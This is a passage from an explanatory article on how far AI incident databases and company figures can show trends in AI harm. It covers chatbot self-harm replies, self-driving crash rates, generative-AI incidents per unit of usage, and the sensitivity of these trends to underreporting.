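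There is some evidence that chatbots' replies about self-harm improved. OpenAI estimates that in real self-harm conversations, the October 2025 update reduced the rate of replies that fell short of its standards by 65%, close to the 60% reduction (from 20% to 8%) in the researchers' figures. Other tests show smaller improvements. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the share of unsafe replies fell by about 45% on each of two sets of self-harm tests, from 12.6% to 6.7% on one and from 19.5% to 11.0% on the other.

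The comparison with older models is less secure. The researchers' figures imply that undesirable replies fell by 87% between GPT-4o, the main model until August 2025, and the October update. Clinicians who rated replies for OpenAI found a reduction of 52%. They agreed on 71% to 77% of ratings across self-harm and two related subjects. If half the replies were undesirable, kappa would be between 0.42 and 0.54. There were no figures for the months before GPT-4o came out in May 2024, so the researchers applied the same 60%.

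ChatGPT's results may not apply to other chatbots either. By May 2026 Google had not published comparable figures for Gemini, the second most used. Recalculating the 2025 estimate under less favourable assumptions gives an idea of how much this matters:

| Assumption | Harm per exposure, 2025 (0.60 in 2024) | Harmful conversations, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' figures | 0.33 | 4.0 million |
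| Other chatbots did not improve | 0.43 | 5.2 million |
| ChatGPT improved by 52%, and only from October | 0.49 | 5.9 million |
| Both | 0.53 | 6.3 million |

The rate falls in every row, so the direction is fairly robust to these two doubts, but the size of the fall ranges from 44% to about 12%. The rate could also have risen if other chatbots became worse. An average can also hide a group whose risk grew. Most of the well-known deaths involved teenagers, who favour companion apps such as Character.AI, and Mengesha and colleagues suggest studying these users separately.

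The trend in total harm depends on more assumptions than the trend in the rate. According to a survey the researchers cite, twice as many American adults used chatbots for health information in 2025 as in 2024. If the share of users who talked to chatbots about suicide was also half as high in 2024, the estimate for that year drops from 2.4 million harmful conversations to 1.2 million. Total harm would then have more than tripled from 2024 to 2025, while harm per exposure would still have fallen from 0.60 to 0.33.

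Yearly totals also don't show the reversal within 2025. By the researchers' figures, the monthly number of harmful conversations rose from about 130,000 in January 2024 to 640,000 in July 2025, then fell back to about 130,000 in December, even though the total for 2025 was higher than for 2024. The researchers acknowledge that their classifier can't detect a spike and reversal within a period.

### When biases don't cancel

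Mengesha and colleagues argue that trends are more robust than totals because stable biases cancel out. A database that records only 1% of harms can still show the right trend, but only if that share stays the same.

Press attention to chatbots and suicide probably grew from 2024 onwards, as several deaths became major news stories and families sued. Families who have read about such a case are more likely to check a relative's chat history, and reporters are more likely to be interested in what they find. Studies of protest coverage likewise found that newspapers covered more protests on subjects already in the news.

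The estimates suggest such a change. AIID recorded two individual cases against an estimated 2.4 million harmful conversations in 2024 and six against an estimated 4 million in 2025, so the recorded share rose by a factor of 1.8. With so few cases, the increase could easily be due to chance, but the figures illustrate how recorded cases can triple while harm rises much less.

For self-driving cars, researchers can compare AIID's trends with official records. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues divided the history of a type of incident into phases, much as epidemiologists do for an outbreak. They did this once with AIID alone and once with the reports that California requires from companies. Agreement between the two sets of phases was barely better than chance (kappa = 0.062). Experts who read the same data identified some turning points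 that the statistics had missed. Reporters cover crashes better than most harms, so AIID's counts are unlikely to track trends in harms from private chatbot conversations any more closely.

### Lower bounds and the option to abstain

The researchers mainly reply that they use incident counts only as a lower bound, since the true harm can't be smaller than the harm a database has already recorded. In the simulation, the bound rules out any harm estimate below the count, but it has no practical effect here because even the inflated figure of 110,025 is less than 3% of the estimated 4 million. Deleting every matching entry from AIID and AIM would still leave the weight for "mitigating" at 58.6%.

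Mengesha and colleagues accept this and say the bound will matter more as incident data improve. They also accept that self-harm conversations are too private and widespread for incident reporting to measure, so they recommend surveys and company data instead. In the meantime, individual entries can still help researchers define the harm they want to measure.

A lower bound can still be wrong if the entries behind it are misread or false. The count for 2025 is at least 10,014 if one accepts the model's reading of the composite entries, but six if one counts only individual cases. Some of those individual cases might also turn out to be false, as the Spring crash did.

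They also reply that researchers can decline to answer, as they did for three of the five questions they worked through. One was whether AI-enabled cyberattacks were causing more data breaches at large financial firms. One source had 117 breaches at such firms in the first year and 50 in the second, while breaches across the whole financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300. The organisations supplying the data change from year to year, most of the breached firms were of unknown size, and no source recorded whether the attackers had used AI. An analyst could have reported either a fall or a rise, so abstaining was sensible.

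They did classify robotaxis and other self-driving vehicles. Companies reported 537 incidents of injury or property damage to the US road safety regulator in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025. The vehicles drove an estimated 57 million miles in 2024 and 187 million in 2025, so the rate fell from 9.4 to about 5.4 incidents per million miles. The classifier gave "mitigating" a weight of 91%. This is better evidence than the chatbot case because the figures for harm and exposure come mostly from separate sources.

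The mileage for 2025 is still uncertain. The researchers estimated it by scaling up Waymo's mileage using the average of two estimates of its share of the industry, 49% of miles and 68% of crash reports. Waymo's share of crashes is a poor guide to its share of miles. Using 49% alone gives about 4.4 incidents per million miles and using 68% alone gives about 7.5, both below the 2024 rate.

### Dividing incidents by usage

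*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report on insurance for AI agents, tries to do something similar for generative AI as a whole. It uses one index of incidents and another of usage, each starting at 1 in 2023. The incident index averages the growth of AIID entries, lawsuits, and two sets of company figures, such as accounts Anthropic banned and notices of illegal content OpenAI received. The usage index averages the growth of user numbers, messages, the amount of text models process, and business spending, which counts double.

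By 2025 the incident index had reached 3.8 and the usage index 19.3, so incidents per unit of usage had fallen to 19.6% of their 2023 level. When Trout and colleagues repeated the calculation without each data series in turn, the 2025 result ranged from 11.2% to 30.9%. They then left out every possible pair of series. Across both tests, the ratio fell in 44 of 45 versions. Trout and colleagues attribute the exception, which left out both AIID and the lawsuits, mainly to missing company data for 2023.

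These checks show that no single series produces the result, but they can't detect an error that several series share. Trout and colleagues suspect that the press covers a shrinking proportion of AI failures as the technology becomes routine, which would lower the ratio even if AI were no safer. Removing AIID raises the 2025 result from 19.6% to 30.9%. This is consistent with AIID missing a growing share of incidents, but AIID may instead measure harms that grew more slowly.

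The choice of denominator matters as much. AIID's generative AI incidents roughly doubled while business spending grew 25-fold, so the ratio of incidents to spending fell to 8.7% of its earlier value. But 25 times the spending doesn't necessarily create 25 times as many opportunities for harm. The only comparison within one company shows a much smaller fall. Between 2024 and 2025, OpenAI's moderation figures grew 5.1-fold and ChatGPT messages grew 5.8-fold, so the ratio fell by about 12%. Better detection may have hidden a larger improvement, since a company that searches harder finds more violations.

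The incident index also mixes harms with attempts that companies stopped, and it doesn't weight cases by severity. Trout and colleagues think the worst incidents have become more serious, from invented refund policies to wrongful death claims, so an insurer could face rising losses even as incidents per use fell. They call their result directional and make no claim about the absolute level of risk. Both their result and the chatbot study suggest that usage has grown faster than harm, but two indirect estimates with weak data on harm are only modest evidence.

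### How much underreporting would overturn a finding

When the probability that an incident is recorded is unknown, researchers can calculate how much it would have to change to reverse a conclusion. Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, propose using bounds that the economist Charles Manski developed for missing data. These bounds give the range of answers that the data allow, which widens as the share of unreported incidents grows.

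If AIID records between 5% and 20% of incidents each year, its 233 incidents for 2024 could represent anything from 1,165 to 4,660, and its 362 for 2025 anything from 1,810 to 7,240. The true number could therefore have fallen by as much as 61% or risen more than sixfold. If we also assume that the recorded share changed by no more than a factor of 1.5 in either direction, the true number rose by between 4% and 133%.

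The same calculation gives a tipping point for any trend:

| Finding | Recorded change | Change in the recorded share that would explain all of it |
|---|---|---|
| More AI incidents in AIID, 2024 to 2025 | up 55% | a rise from 10% to 15.5% |
| More complaints to the FBI about investment fraud, 2024 to 2025 | up about 50% | a rise from 4.8% to 7.3% |
| Fewer self-driving incidents per mile, 2024 to 2025 | down 42% | a fall of 42% |
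| Fewer generative AI incidents per use, 2023 to 2025 | down 80% | a fall of 80% |

The 10% in the first row is only an illustration. The 4.8% is the share of fraud victims who complained to a government body or the Better Business Bureau, a consumer organisation, according to older surveys that Mengesha and colleagues cite. At that rate, a publicity campaign that persuaded another 2.5% of victims to complain would make fraud appear to rise by 50%.

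Srivastava and Sah also suggest the E-value, which measures how strong a hidden common cause would have to be to explain an association. For a risk ratio RR, it is RR + √(RR × (RR − 1)). If highly automated systems seemed to cause harm twice as often as others, a hidden factor such as company size would have to be linked to both automation and harm by a ratio of at least about 3.4 to explain the difference. The E-value understates the risk from press bias, because reporters would need to be only twice as likely to cover failures of highly automated systems to create the same false association.

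A tipping point doesn't show whether the recorded share changed that much. AIID's share could plausibly rise by half in a year if a few contributors searched more thoroughly. An 80% fall in two years is harder to believe, although reporters may well have lost interest in minor chatbot errors. For self-driving vehicles, the regulator relaxed some reporting thresholds in 2025, which could explain part of the 42% fall. Applying the 2025 thresholds to the 2024 reports would show how much of the fall came from that change.
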